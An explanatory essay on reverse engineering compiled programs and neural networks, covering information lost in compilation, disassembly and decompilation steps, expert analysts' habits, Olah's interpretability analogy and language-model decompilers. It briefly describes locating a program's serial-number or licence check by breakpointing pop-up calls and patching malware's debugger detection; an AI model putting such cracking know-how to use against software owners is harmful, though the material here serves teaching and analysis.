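# Reading Machine-Written Code and Neural Networks Without a Design Specification

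## What is lost when only the low-level code survives

Reverse engineering means working out what a finished system does, and how, by studying the system itself rather than its plans. Programmers do this when they don't have a program's source code, because a company lost it, a vendor never published it, or the program is malware whose author kept it secret. More recently, researchers have tried to reverse engineer neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, for which no such plans ever existed.

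Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that people can read and edit. A processor can only execute *machine code*, a string of numbers that encode small steps such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction. A program called a *compiler* translates source code into machine code, and vendors ship the resulting file, called a *binary*. *Assembly* is a more readable form of machine code that uses a short word in place of each instruction's number.

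### One line of C

Here is a complete function in C. It takes two whole numbers that cannot be negative (`unsigned`) and returns their sum.

```c
unsigned add(unsigned x, unsigned y) { return x + y; }
```

For a 64-bit ARM processor, the kind in most phones, an optimising compiler turns this into two instructions. The machine code is on the left and the assembly on the right.

```
0b000020    add  w0, w1, w0
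d65f03c0    ret
```

`w0` and `w1` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. By convention, the caller puts the two numbers there before the call and reads the answer from `w0` afterwards.

The names `add`, `x` and `y` are gone, and so is part of the type. The registers show that the numbers are 32 bits wide, but not whether they were declared `unsigned`, because the processor adds signed and unsigned numbers with the same instruction. A comment explaining what the sum was for would have been lost even earlier, since compilers drop comments while parsing the text, according to *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names.

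The choice of instruction isn't much of a clue either. In an example from Handmade Network, a programmers' community wiki, a near-identical function becomes `lea eax, [rdi+rsi]` on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. The `lea` instruction is meant to calculate memory addresses, but this function doesn't involve any. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) explains that compilers use `lea` because it can add two registers and put the result in another, leaving both originals intact.

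Worse for the reviewer, many different sources end up as the same binary. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025) Godbolt compiled four very different ways of computing x + y, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, and got the same single `add` each time. The compiler first rewrites a program into a standard internal form, and in that form the four look alike. A blog post that reproduces the experiment, *Study Notes* (2026), prints the version that calls itself. Its body is

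```c
return y <= 0 ? x : add(x + 1, y - 1);
```

which moves units from `y` to `x` one at a time until `y` runs out. Without optimisation the compiler produces 23 instructions, one of which calls the function again, so the programmer's odd idea is still plain to see. With optimisation it produces the two instructions above. Someone who holds only those eight bytes cannot tell whether the programmer wrote the sensible version or the silly one.

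Larger programs lose the same information and more. Loops and conditions become jumps between instructions. The compiler may also paste the body of one function into another, an optimisation called *inlining*. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on matching source code to binaries, notes that one function in a binary can therefore contain the code of several source functions.

*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) argues that types should in theory be easier to recover than names, because a type affects how data is laid out in memory. But more than one type can fit the same layout. *Superset Decompilation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record called `Point` with two whole-number fields, `x` and `y`. In the binary, `y` is just the number that begins four bytes into the record. An array of two numbers would have the same layout,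 so either reading is possible. Whether `x` can be negative is recoverable, but only from a signed comparison later in the function.

Compilers can keep some of this information on request. A *symbol table* lists the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and debugging information links the machine code to lines, variable names and data structures in the source. The program runs without either, so vendors commonly remove both, which leaves a *stripped* binary. *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on recovering source code with language models, gives an example in which functions with names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` end up with labels derived from their memory addresses after stripping.

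*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 405 studies of translating binaries back into high-level code and concluded that the process does not generally recover the unique original. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models for the same task, accordingly set a more modest goal of producing readable code that does the same thing as the original. Whether such code is enough depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

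### Behaviour, mechanism and intent

A program's *behaviour* is which outputs it produces from which inputs. Its *mechanism* is how it gets from those inputs to those outputs. Its *intent* is what someone meant it to do. A reviewer may know one of these without knowing the others.

Compilation preserves a program's behaviour in full. If anything, the binary is a better guide to that behaviour than the source code, since the binary is what runs. The reviewer can run it on chosen inputs and record the results, but testing every input can be impractical even for simple code. The little addition function takes 2<sup>64</sup> different pairs of numbers, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. To determine what happens on untested inputs, the reviewer has to analyse the code.

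The main evidence for mechanism is the instructions and the intermediate values that appear in registers and memory during a run. The reviewer can also make a *causal intervention* by changing one of those values mid-run and observing the effect on the output. Matching outputs are weak evidence here, because plain addition and the unit-by-unit version compute the same sums differently. That difference can matter. For the largest possible `y`, the optimised binary from *Study Notes* returns at once, but the unoptimised one uses 32 bytes for every pending call, so it would need roughly 137 gigabytes of memory and would crash long before it finished.

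The mechanism in a binary may differ from the one the programmer wrote. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) shows a loop that adds up whole numbers, which the compiler replaces with the formula v(v − 1)/2. A reviewer who reads that binary correctly will report a formula, even though the programmer correctly remembers writing a loop.

Intent is harder. Consider a function that *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) prints with and without its symbols. It receives a memory address. If the address is zero it returns zero, and otherwise it returns the number stored four bytes further on. That is a full account of the behaviour and the mechanism, and it leaves a reader none the wiser about the purpose. With symbols, the function has the name `rtp_sess_ssrc`. RTP is a protocol for sending audio and video over networks, and the SSRC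 is the number that identifies the source of a stream, so the function evidently looks up that number for a session. In the stripped binary the name is `FUN_00100d30`. (The original name is still only testimony. Programmers misname things.)

Even the original source may not show what the programmer intended. The addition function works with 32-bit numbers, so 4,294,967,295 plus 1 gives 0. This is probably what the programmer wanted in a checksum, but it is a serious defect in a bank balance, and the line of C is the same in both programs. It therefore helps to distinguish the *design source* from a *specification*. The design source is the code, requirements or notes from which people made a system. A specification states what the system is supposed to do, so a reviewer can judge the system's behaviour against it. Requirements may contain a specification, but code on its own usually does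 not.

*Programming as Theory Building* (Peter Naur, 1985) argues that even good documentation cannot replace the programmers' own understanding of a program. Naur calls this understanding a "theory" and considers it the main product of programming. It lets programmers explain how the program relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is and see how a new demand fits in. He describes a group that set out to extend another group's compiler, with the annotated program text, extensive design documents and personal advice from the original group. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the documents discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original group spotted the problem instantly.

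Naur concludes that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". That seems too strong for his evidence, which is two cases from his own experience or from people close to the work. He softens the claim a few lines later, saying that a revived theory may differ from the original and so may not fit the program text. This weaker claim is more useful. A reviewer can build an account of what a program is for, and it may serve well, but the reviewer can't be sure from the program text and its documents that the program's makers had the same account.

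### Three situations

A reviewer is in a comparatively good position when people wrote the program and its source has since disappeared. The programmers had a purpose, and traces of it may survive in manuals, old versions, the files the program reads and writes, or a retired employee's memory. There was also one definite original source, so a claim about it is true or false even if nobody can now check.

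Machine-written code may come from a language model responding to a prompt, or from a search procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs and kept whichever scored best. The source may well be readable, with sensible names and comments, but the surviving evidence of intent may amount to the prompt, some tests or the score. A prompt records what someone asked for, often in a sentence or two, and tests and scores cover only what they measure. The comments come from the same process as the code, so they are poor independent evidence of what the person wanted. Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, but code that no person has studied never had such a team.

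A trained neural network is stranger still. A network passes numbers through a series of *layers*. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by *weights*, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sums:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list of numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants that also count as weights, and f might be the rule "replace negative numbers with zero". Each unit of such a layer is a *neuron*. If a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 and a constant of zero, and receives 3 and 1, it computes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and so outputs 0. These intermediate values are called *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

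Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start random. *Training* runs the network on examples, measures with a formula (the *objective*) how far the outputs fall short, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats. People write code for the layers and the training procedure, but much the same code can yield a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the examples. The training data and the objective are evidence of intent, much as a prompt or a score is, but no program that set out the mechanism existed at any stage.

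### Olah's comparison

Why think that methods for binaries have anything to offer here? The best-known case for it comes from Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, and Olah, one of its leading researchers, matches its objects to those of ordinary software:

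| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters (the weights) |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture (the arrangement of layers) |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Informally, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. The word "direction" is used because a feature may correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single one.

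The argument that goes with the table starts from the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the size of the input. A small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. No one will learn what a network does by going through them all. Olah argues that considering only realistic pictures does not help much, since an arbitrary object could enter any natural image from any side. Yet programmers understand programs with enormous input spaces, because the code describes the behaviour without growing exponentially with the input. A network's parameters are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often understand those eventually.

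The argument depends on more than finiteness, since a table listing the answer to each of the 2<sup>64</sup> additions is also finite but useless to a reader. The single instruction is better because it is short and its parts mean something. Olah says the parameters help *if* we can somehow understand them. The operating system is also a more favorable example than it looks, because people designed it in pieces that other people could follow, and no one did that for a network. Olah describes the essay as an informal note on intuitions, and it reports no experiment showing that the parallel holds for a whole network.

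Olah openly assumes that a network's activations split into parts that a person can understand separately. Reverse engineering a network generally requires this, though some special networks allow a way around it. A line of code such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` are, so the reverse engineer of a binary must first divide memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so it has a meaning only if those activations do.

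Single neurons sometimes serve as the parts. Olah suggests that the fixed rule f encourages this, just as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store things in whole bytes. But many neurons do not correspond to any one feature, and researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons (*superposition*). It is also unclear what should count as a feature. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah wants a definition that distinguishes the two but does not claim to have a satisfactory one.

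The `Point` record in the binary was a mild form of this problem, since it could equally have been an array. The programmer's declaration determined which it was, even if the reviewer never sees that declaration. A trained network has no such declaration, so any particular way of dividing up its activations has to be justified by how the network uses them.

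## Turning machine code back into readable source

A reviewer who has only a binary rarely translates all of it. Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and reading assembly is slow. In *RE-mind* (2022), an experiment on how novices and experts read assembly, 72 people spent an average of nearly four hours each on two unfamiliar binaries. So the reviewer first has to find the part of the program that matters.

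### Finding the part worth reading

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains Nanda's notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona thinks translating a whole program is a waste of time. Instead, he runs the program on many inputs, guesses how it works, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses. He reads code closely only once he has some idea of what it does. In his experience, beginners trace every value from register to register and never ask what the code is for.

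Suppose an analyst wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks serial numbers. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, which a Windows program can show by calling the system function `MessageBoxA`. The analyst opens the program in a *debugger*, a tool that can pause a running program and display its registers and memory, and sets a *breakpoint* (a place to pause) on every such call. Then the analyst types in a wrong number and sees where the program stops. The debugger can then list the *call stack*, the chain of functions waiting for the current one to finish. The code that rejected the number is somewhere up that chain.

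Yona's other example doesn't require a debugger. Code that decompresses an image multiplies many floating-point numbers (numbers that can have a fractional part), which other parts of a program rarely do. If the code that handles image files calls a block full of these multiplications, that block is very likely the decompressor, though the call alone would be weak evidence.

This works because images come in a few standard formats, so the analyst knows in advance roughly what the code must do with them. Analysts of neural networks have no such advance knowledge, according to Nanda's notes, and finding out how a network represents its inputs is hard in itself.

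Yona is one expert describing his own habits. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2020). Most of them analysed malware or looked for security holes. Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work while an interviewer watched and asked about their decisions. Three used practice programs because their real work was confidential.

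Votipka and colleagues found that the work fell into three phases. The participants began with an *overview*. In this phase, 15 of the 16 listed the program's strings (text such as error messages) and its calls to library and system functions. Seven also ran the program to see how it behaved. One got a pop-up about the limits of the free version and searched the binary for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

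Next came *sub-component scanning*, in which participants skimmed the functions that looked promising. They looked for what the paper calls beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. Strings and library calls are useful again here, as are the shapes of loops and branches. Constants can be even more useful. For example, the MD5 checksum algorithm starts from fixed numbers, and an analyst can identify the algorithm by searching for one of them online.

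In the last phase, *focused experimentation*, participants tested specific guesses. One participant suspected that some malware used a published encryption method called Blowfish, so he ran the malware and an open-source Blowfish on a file of zeros to compare the results. Nine participants resorted to reading line by line, but the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. One of them was partway through a function in a card game when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, realised that the code represented a deck of cards, and stopped reading. Participants then returned to scanning with better questions, based on what they had learned in this phase.

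This kind of study can't show how common these habits are or how well they work. The participants were also retracing projects whose outcome they already knew, so they probably left out some dead ends. Still, they worked much as Yona recommends.

### Separating instructions from data

Most of these shortcuts work only after a tool has made a first pass over the file. Two common tools are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released to the public in 2019, and IDA, a commercial product whose makers also sell the Hex-Rays decompiler. Both start with *disassembly*, the translation of machine code into assembly. Translating one instruction is easy because the processor's manual gives the meaning of every code, but it is difficult to know where the instructions are.

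x86 instructions vary in length. The five bytes `b8 c3 00 00 00` mean "put 195 in register `eax`", but a disassembler that starts one byte late will read `c3`, which means "return from this function". Programs also store data among the instructions, and nothing in the bytes marks which is which.

*Linear sweep* starts at the beginning of the code and decodes one instruction after another. It misreads any data mixed in with the code, although on x86 it tends to return to decoding instructions correctly afterwards (*Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, 2025). *Recursive descent* (or recursive traversal) starts at the program's entry point and follows its jumps and calls. This normally avoids data, because the program never jumps there, but it can't follow a jump whose destination the program calculates as it runs. Compilers often produce such jumps from a `switch` statement, which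 chooses between many cases. They store the address of each case in a *jump table*, and the program looks up the one it needs.

Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*, compared linear sweep and recursive descent on 3,788 binaries. They compiled the programs themselves and recorded the location of every instruction so they could check the tools' output. The linear-sweep tool objdump found at least 99.9% of the instructions on average. But on OpenSSL, a cryptography library with a lot of data in its assembly files, only about 85% of the instructions it reported were real. Recursive descent alone made hardly any mistakes but missed 49% of the code.

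Real tools therefore start with recursive descent and fill the gaps by guesswork. For instance, they search for byte patterns that usually open a function, which recovered about another 32% of the code in these tests. Sometimes they have better evidence, because Linux compilers normally include error-recovery tables that also list where functions begin. At a common optimisation level, Ghidra found 95% of the instructions with the tables and 81% without them.

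Guesses also cause errors. About 65% of the false instructions in Ghidra's output came from calls to functions that never return, such as one that shuts the program down. Ghidra treated these calls as if they would return, and decoded the bytes after them as instructions.

These figures are for old versions (Ghidra's was from 2019) and unobfuscated programs. Newer versions may well do better, but they still have to guess, because no general method can work out the destination of every computed jump in advance.

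### One function, from assembly to C

Disassembly gives the reviewer a long list of instructions. A decompiler turns that list into something like C. It is built like a compiler but translates in the opposite direction, from low-level code to source. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on neural decompilers, traces this design to a 1994 dissertation by Cifuentes.

Here is an invented function from a stripped binary for 64-bit ARM. The numbers on the left are addresses, and the notes on the right are for the reader.

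```
4005d0   mov   w2, #0         ; w2 = 0
4005d4   cmp   w1, #0         ; compare w1 with 0
4005d8   b.le  4005f0         ; if it is 0 or less, go to 4005f0
4005dc   ldr   w3, [x0, #8]   ; load 4 bytes from address x0 + 8
4005e0   add   w2, w2, w3     ; add them to w2
4005e4   add   x0, x0, #24    ; move x0 on by 24
4005e8   subs  w1, w1, #1     ; take 1 from w1
4005ec   b.ne  4005dc         ; if w1 is not 0, go to 4005dc
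4005f0   mov   w0, w2         ; put the answer in w0
4005f4   ret                  ; return to the caller
```

`x0` is a 64-bit register and `w0` is its lower half. The two arguments arrive in registers 0 and 1, as in the addition function.

The decompiler first cuts the function into *basic blocks*, stretches of code that always run from top to bottom. This function has three. The entry block ends with the jump at `4005d8`, the loop block runs from `4005dc` to `4005ec`, and the exit block is the last two instructions. The blocks and the arrows showing where execution can go next form the *control-flow graph*. The entry block leads to the loop or straight to the exit, and the loop block leads to the exit or back to itself.

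The next step is *lifting*, which translates the instructions into an *intermediate representation*, a simpler language that spells out everything each instruction does. Hex-Rays has one called microcode and Ghidra has P-code, according to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 decompilation studies. Lifting lets the later steps work with a single language, whatever processor the binary was for.

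Lifting makes the code longer at first. The `cmp` instruction, for example, sets four one-bit flags, and `b.le` jumps if a certain combination of them holds. In full, the two instructions mean:

```
N = (w1 < 0)        (negative)
Z = (w1 == 0)       (zero)
C = 1               (carry)
V = 0               (overflow)
if Z == 1 or N != V, go to the exit block
```

*Data-flow analysis* then tracks where each value comes from and where the program uses it. No instruction in this function reads C, so the decompiler can delete the line that sets it. V is always 0, so `N != V` means that N is 1. The decompiler then substitutes the definitions of N and Z, which reduces the condition and branch to "if w1 <= 0, go to the exit block". Compilers use the same kinds of simplification to make programs faster.

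The analysis must also separate values that share a register. `x0` first holds an address, but by the end its lower half holds the answer, so treating both as one variable would be confusing. A common solution is *static single assignment form*, which gives each newly assigned value its own name. Boomerang, an open-source decompiler, performs all its main analyses on code in this form, according to Abusabha and Hwang.

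The decompiler infers types from how the program uses each value. The program loads memory from `x0`, so `x0` must hold an address. It loads 4 bytes and adds them with an integer instruction, so they are a 32-bit integer. `b.le` is a signed test, so the count in `w1` is signed. The program only adds the numbers in memory, which doesn't show whether they are signed, so the decompiler has to choose and can choose wrongly. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a decompiler that picked the wrong integer type and then couldn't work out the size of an array, because the user determined how much of the array the program used.

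The last automatic step is *control-flow structuring*, which *CF-GKAT* (2024), a paper on checking it, describes as expressing the graph in constructs such as if-then-else and while loops. The loop block makes its test at the bottom, so it becomes a `do … while` loop. The jump that can skip it becomes an `if`. In Ghidra's style, the result would look something like this:

```c
int FUN_004005d0(long param_1, int param_2)
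{
  int iVar1;
  iVar1 = 0;
  if (0 < param_2) {
    do {
      iVar1 = iVar1 + *(int *)(param_1 + 8);
      param_1 = param_1 + 24;
      param_2 = param_2 + -1;
    } while (param_2 != 0);
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

This is *pseudo-C*, and the rest is up to the analyst. An `if` around a `do … while` loop is what compilers often make of an ordinary `for` loop. The steps of 24 bytes suggest an array of records, each with a number 8 bytes in. As for what the number is, suppose the only caller of this function hands the result to `printf`, the standard C function for printing text, along with the string `"%d items in stock"`. The analyst might then write:

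```c
struct stock_item {
    char unknown_0[8];
    int  quantity;
    char unknown_12[12];
};

int total_stock(struct stock_item *items, int count)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += items[i].quantity;
    return total;
}
```

It's a big improvement, but some of it comes from the code and some from the analyst:

| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
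| The function adds up 4-byte whole numbers | `ldr w3`, followed by an integer `add` | Derived |
| The numbers are 24 bytes apart, and the first is at `x0` + 8 | The constants 8 and 24 | Derived |
| The count is signed, and zero or less gives a total of 0 | `b.le` | Derived |
| The numbers are signed | `%d` prints signed numbers | Guess, since programmers do sometimes print unsigned numbers this way |
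| Each 24 bytes is one record, starting at `x0` | None in this function | Guess |
| The source had a `for` loop | Compilers' habits | Guess, but the behaviour is the same either way |
| The numbers are quantities of stock | The string in the caller | Guess |

The record is a guess. Twenty-four bytes is also the size of six 4-byte numbers, so the function could be adding up the third column of a six-column table. That code would compile to the same ten instructions. Other functions that use the same memory may show which reading is right. If one of them reads an 8-byte fractional number from byte 16, the memory isn't a table of 4-byte numbers.

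Experts do a lot of this tidying by hand. Of the 16 participants in Votipka and colleagues' study, 14 renamed variables as they worked and eight reconstructed data structures. Renaming is risky, because once the analyst enters `total_stock`, the tool will show that name wherever the program calls the function, and a month later it will look as certain as the 24. A name like `maybe_total_stock` is ugly but safer, because it shows that the name is a guess.

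### When the compiler has rearranged the code

The example was kind to the analyst, since the assembly still had the rough shape of the source. Optimising compilers often change that shape. One common change is *loop unrolling*, which does the work of several passes through a loop in one. Unrolled once, the loop from the example would look like this, with some extra code elsewhere for odd counts:

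```
loop:   ldr   w3, [x0, #8]
        ldr   w4, [x0, #32]
        add   w2, w2, w3
        add   w2, w2, w4
        add   x0, x0, #48
        subs  w1, w1, #2
        b.ne  loop
```

Each record is 24 bytes long with a number at byte 8, and the code processes two records at a time. An analyst who reads this at face value will instead report one 48-byte record with numbers at bytes 8 and 32. The two loads are exactly 24 bytes apart, which is half of 48, and the program does the same thing with both numbers. The extra code for odd counts is also evidence of the shorter record, because it handles a single 24-byte record.

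Inlining can hide a function's original form. If the compiler pastes `total_stock` into three callers and drops the original, the analyst will find three copies of the loop and no separate function to name. The copies may also differ. If one caller always passes 12 records, the compiler can leave out that copy's test for an empty list, and an analyst who has only that copy can't tell that the original function handled empty lists.

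Compilers also replace slow arithmetic with faster equivalents. To divide an unsigned 32-bit number by 10, a compiler will typically multiply it by 3,435,973,837 and discard the lowest 35 bits of the result. This always gives the right answer because the multiplier is just over a tenth of 2<sup>35</sup>, but a reader who hasn't seen the trick might mistake it for cryptography. Decompilers store a list of such patterns and turn them back into the plain operation. According to Abusabha and Hwang, Cifuentes's early decompiler, dcc, already did this.

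When a function ends by calling another, compilers often replace that call, known as a *tail call*, with a plain jump. A decompiler may then show the two functions as one. Pang and colleagues found that tools detect tail calls with various rules of thumb, all fallible. Ghidra never treated a conditional jump as a tail call, so it missed 21.6% of tail calls.

### Signs of a bad translation

Some decompiler failures are easy to see because the output shows that information is missing. Ghidra uses `undefined4` as a placeholder for 4 bytes whose type it has not determined. An expression with a raw offset, such as `*(int *)(param_1 + 8)`, usually means that the decompiler has not recognised a record. The analyst can repair both by supplying the record's layout.

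Tangled `goto` statements, which jump to another line, are a sign that structuring has failed. C's loops and conditions each have one entry point, so when the graph lets execution jump into the middle of a loop, the decompiler inserts a `goto` to preserve the program's behaviour. Some of these jumps come from the compiler, which may have merged identical pieces of code or moved code around. *Decaf* reports on a structuring algorithm that recognises and undoes such changes. The programmer may also have written a `goto` in the original source.

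Clean pseudo-C that is wrong is much more dangerous than correct pseudo-C that is hard to read. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) summarizes results from D-Helix, a tool that flagged 4,515 of about 93,000 functions as incorrectly decompiled by Ghidra and found 17 previously unreported decompiler bugs. That is just under 5% of the functions, so if the rate holds for the program at hand, a reviewer who reads a few dozen functions should expect to meet one or two such errors.

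One of the experts in Votipka and colleagues' study spends most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler, against the advice of friends who trust only assembly. He says it is "only wrong in specific ways", which he has learned to recognise. When the output seems to show an infinite loop where no programmer would write one, he suspects the decompiler. Five of the 16 participants said that they switch to a more exact view of the code when they have doubts. But relying on suspicion catches only errors that look odd. A subtraction where there should be an addition looks normal, and finding it takes a systematic comparison with the original binary.

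Another option is to trade readability for reliability. FoxDec, one of the decompilers in Abusabha and Hwang's review, uses a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to verify its control-flow graph. Where it cannot recover precise types, it reinterprets raw memory instead. A reviewer who needs to trust every line may prefer FoxDec's output to the more readable code from Hex-Rays.

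The choice of decompiler also matters when a language model repairs the output. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of pairings of decompilers and language models, switching the decompiler from RetDec to IDA raised the share of programs that at least partly worked from 1.1% to 22.3%, far more than any change of model did.

### Reading the code and running it

Everything from disassembly to structuring is *static analysis*, which is done without running the program. *Dynamic analysis* means running the program and observing its behavior. Most participants in Votipka and colleagues' study read the code before running experiments, and 14 of the 16 had to transfer addresses and values between static and dynamic tools by hand.

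Static analysis can cover paths that the program rarely takes, so it can rule out behavior that repeated runs cannot. One participant wanted to know whether a program could ever read a piece of memory before writing to it. He checked every path through the relevant function and found two that skipped the write. Both returned −1, which made the program quit before it reached the read, so it could never read the memory before writing to it.

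Static analysis, however, is poor at recovering anything the program determines only as it runs, such as the destination of a computed jump or the contents of a message from a server. Running the program reveals these directly. Abusabha and Hwang describe an early system, also by Cifuentes and colleagues, that ran binaries to collect this information and fed it back into the decompiler. Some malware unpacks its real code only after it starts, so there is very little to read beforehand.

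In the stock example, a debugger could quickly show whether the data is really a six-column table. The analyst would pause the program at `4005dc` and look at the 24 bytes that start at `x0`. If the first eight bytes were the address of the text "hex bolt, 6 mm", they would point to the item's name rather than hold two columns of numbers. But if the list had items in it on every run, the analyst would have to read the `b.le` instruction to learn what the function does with an empty list.

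Running the program isn't always practical. One participant who was studying the software of a cheap camera only read the code, because building a simulated camera to run it on would have taken too long. Malware may also check for a debugger and behave differently if it finds one. Another participant altered the program so that this check never detected the debugger.

Five participants altered binaries in this way to force them down a particular path. This quickly shows what a rarely used branch does, but it skips the conditions that normally guard that branch. The analyst still has to work out, usually by reading the code, whether any real input could reach the branch.

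## Using a language model as a decompiler

A conventional decompiler leaves the analyst to choose names, work out record layouts and do much of the tidying. A language model can do all of this in seconds. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text one *token* (a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol) at a time. After training on enough C, a model will usually suggest a sensible name for `param_1`. But predicting a name does not involve checking that it is right, or that the code around it still does what the binary does.

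### Assembly or pseudo-C

Language-model decompilers have two basic designs. An *end-to-end* system translates assembly directly into C, while a *refinement* system rewrites the pseudo-C from a conventional decompiler. For the stock-counting function, the first would receive the ten ARM instructions, and the second would receive Ghidra's version with `param_1 + 8`. LLM4Decompile, a widely used family of models, includes both types.

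Training examples are easy to produce, because anyone can compile open-source code and pair the resulting binary with its source. *Decaf* used ExeBench, a public collection of C functions that come with test inputs. It compiled them with GCC, once without optimisation and once at a common optimisation level, and ran Ghidra on the results. This produced about 1.35 million pairs from stripped binaries, with Ghidra's pseudo-C as the input and the programmer's source as the target output. An end-to-end system trains on the same kind of pair, but with assembly as the input. Other systems skip this training and instruct a general-purpose model to improve the pseudo-C.

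Kohli and colleagues tested the choice of input directly. They gave one general-purpose model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the same 50 functions at two optimisation levels and in four forms. The model's C passed the functions' tests 6% of the time when it worked from raw machine code, 25% from assembly, 8% from Ghidra's P-code and 47% from pseudo-C. P-code's low score is surprising because P-code is more explicit than assembly, but models may have seen very little of it.

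These percentages are rough because there were only 100 samples per form, but pseudo-C has a large lead. The conventional decompiler has already found the loops and separated the variables, and its output is shorter than the assembly. However, a refinement model inherits the decompiler's mistakes. If Ghidra has dropped an instruction, a model that receives only the pseudo-C can't detect the omission.

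### What the training rewards

The usual training objective, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, write it, is to minimise

L = −Σ log P(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where the x<sub>i</sub> after the input are the tokens of the original source, and P is the probability that the model gives each one when it has the input and all the earlier tokens. L is low when the model gives a high probability to exactly the text that the programmer wrote. Nobody runs the code at any point.

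Suppose a function has 60 tokens, and one of them is an operator that decides when a loop stops. Model A gives a probability of 0.9 to every correct token except that operator, which gets 0.3, so its L is 7.4. Model B gives 0.9 to every correct token, including the operator, except for ten tokens in variable names, which get 0.3 each, so its L is 17.3. Training therefore favours model A, even though its likely mistake breaks the function and model B's are harmless.

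Training on this objective still helps, and a model that predicted the source perfectly would also get the behaviour right. *Decaf* started from an LLM4Decompile model that got 24.0% of one set of stripped, optimised functions right at the first attempt. Further training on pairs that included the type declarations raised this to 59.1%. But the objective gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter most to a reviewer.

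*Decaf* opens with a good example of the result. The original function splits a whole number into two factors. It tries x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, divides the number by x, and calls the rounded-down answer y. It stops when x has reached y *and* the two multiply to the right number. LLM4Decompile produced a tidy version without the second condition. With the same variable names in both, the difference comes down to this:

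```c
if (x >= y && x * y == size) break;   /* original, simplified */
if (x >= y) break;                    /* LLM4Decompile */
```

For 12, both versions return 4 and 3, so a reviewer who tested only that input would find no difference. For 10, the original returns 5 and 2, but the model's version returns 3 and 3.

### Feedback from compilers and test runs

Newer systems add evidence from outside the model, and the easiest source to use is a compiler. When Kohli and colleagues had Gemma revise its code once using compiler errors, the share of its functions that passed their tests rose from 47% to 59%. Compiler errors don't show whether the logic is right, so much of that gain must come from functions that were already nearly correct but didn't compile. Readability fell by 18% because the model added defensive code to avoid compiler errors.

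Running the code provides better evidence. DecLLM, one of the systems in Kohli and colleagues' review, recompiles and runs the model's attempt, then passes compiler errors, memory errors and wrong outputs back to the model, for up to 15 rounds. PCodeTrans uses breakpoints to find where the new program behaves differently from the original.

AutoDecompiler goes further and trains a model to use such feedback. After ordinary training on source text, the model practises on 10,000 functions with up to three attempts at each. Every attempt earns a reward:

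r = 0.5 R<sub>C</sub> + 1.0 R<sub>exe</sub> + 0.3 R<sub>syn</sub> + 0.2 R<sub>sem</sub>

R<sub>C</sub> is 1 if the output is a valid C-like function and −1 if not. R<sub>exe</sub> is −1 if the code doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes or times out, −0.3 if it gives a wrong output and 1 if it passes every test. The last two terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the output matches the original's syntax and the flow of values between its variables. A near-perfect copy with one wrong output therefore earns at most 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, while a function that passes every test earns at least 1.5, even if it looks nothing like the original. A further penalty applies when a later attempt is worse than an earlier one.

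In one of the paper's examples, the original function fills an array with numbers that go up in twos. The model's first attempt compiled and was easy to read, but for an input of 3 it returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7. When given the failed test, the model corrected the formula.

Liu and colleagues compared their 6.7-billion-parameter model before and after this practice, with pseudo-C as the input and three attempts in both cases. On a C translation of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the pass rate rose from 72.8% to 94.1%. On MBPP, a larger set of the same kind, it rose only from 62.2% to 64.8%. Several of the trained models' HumanEval scores, such as 93.52%, don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 164, so they may cover only part of the set.

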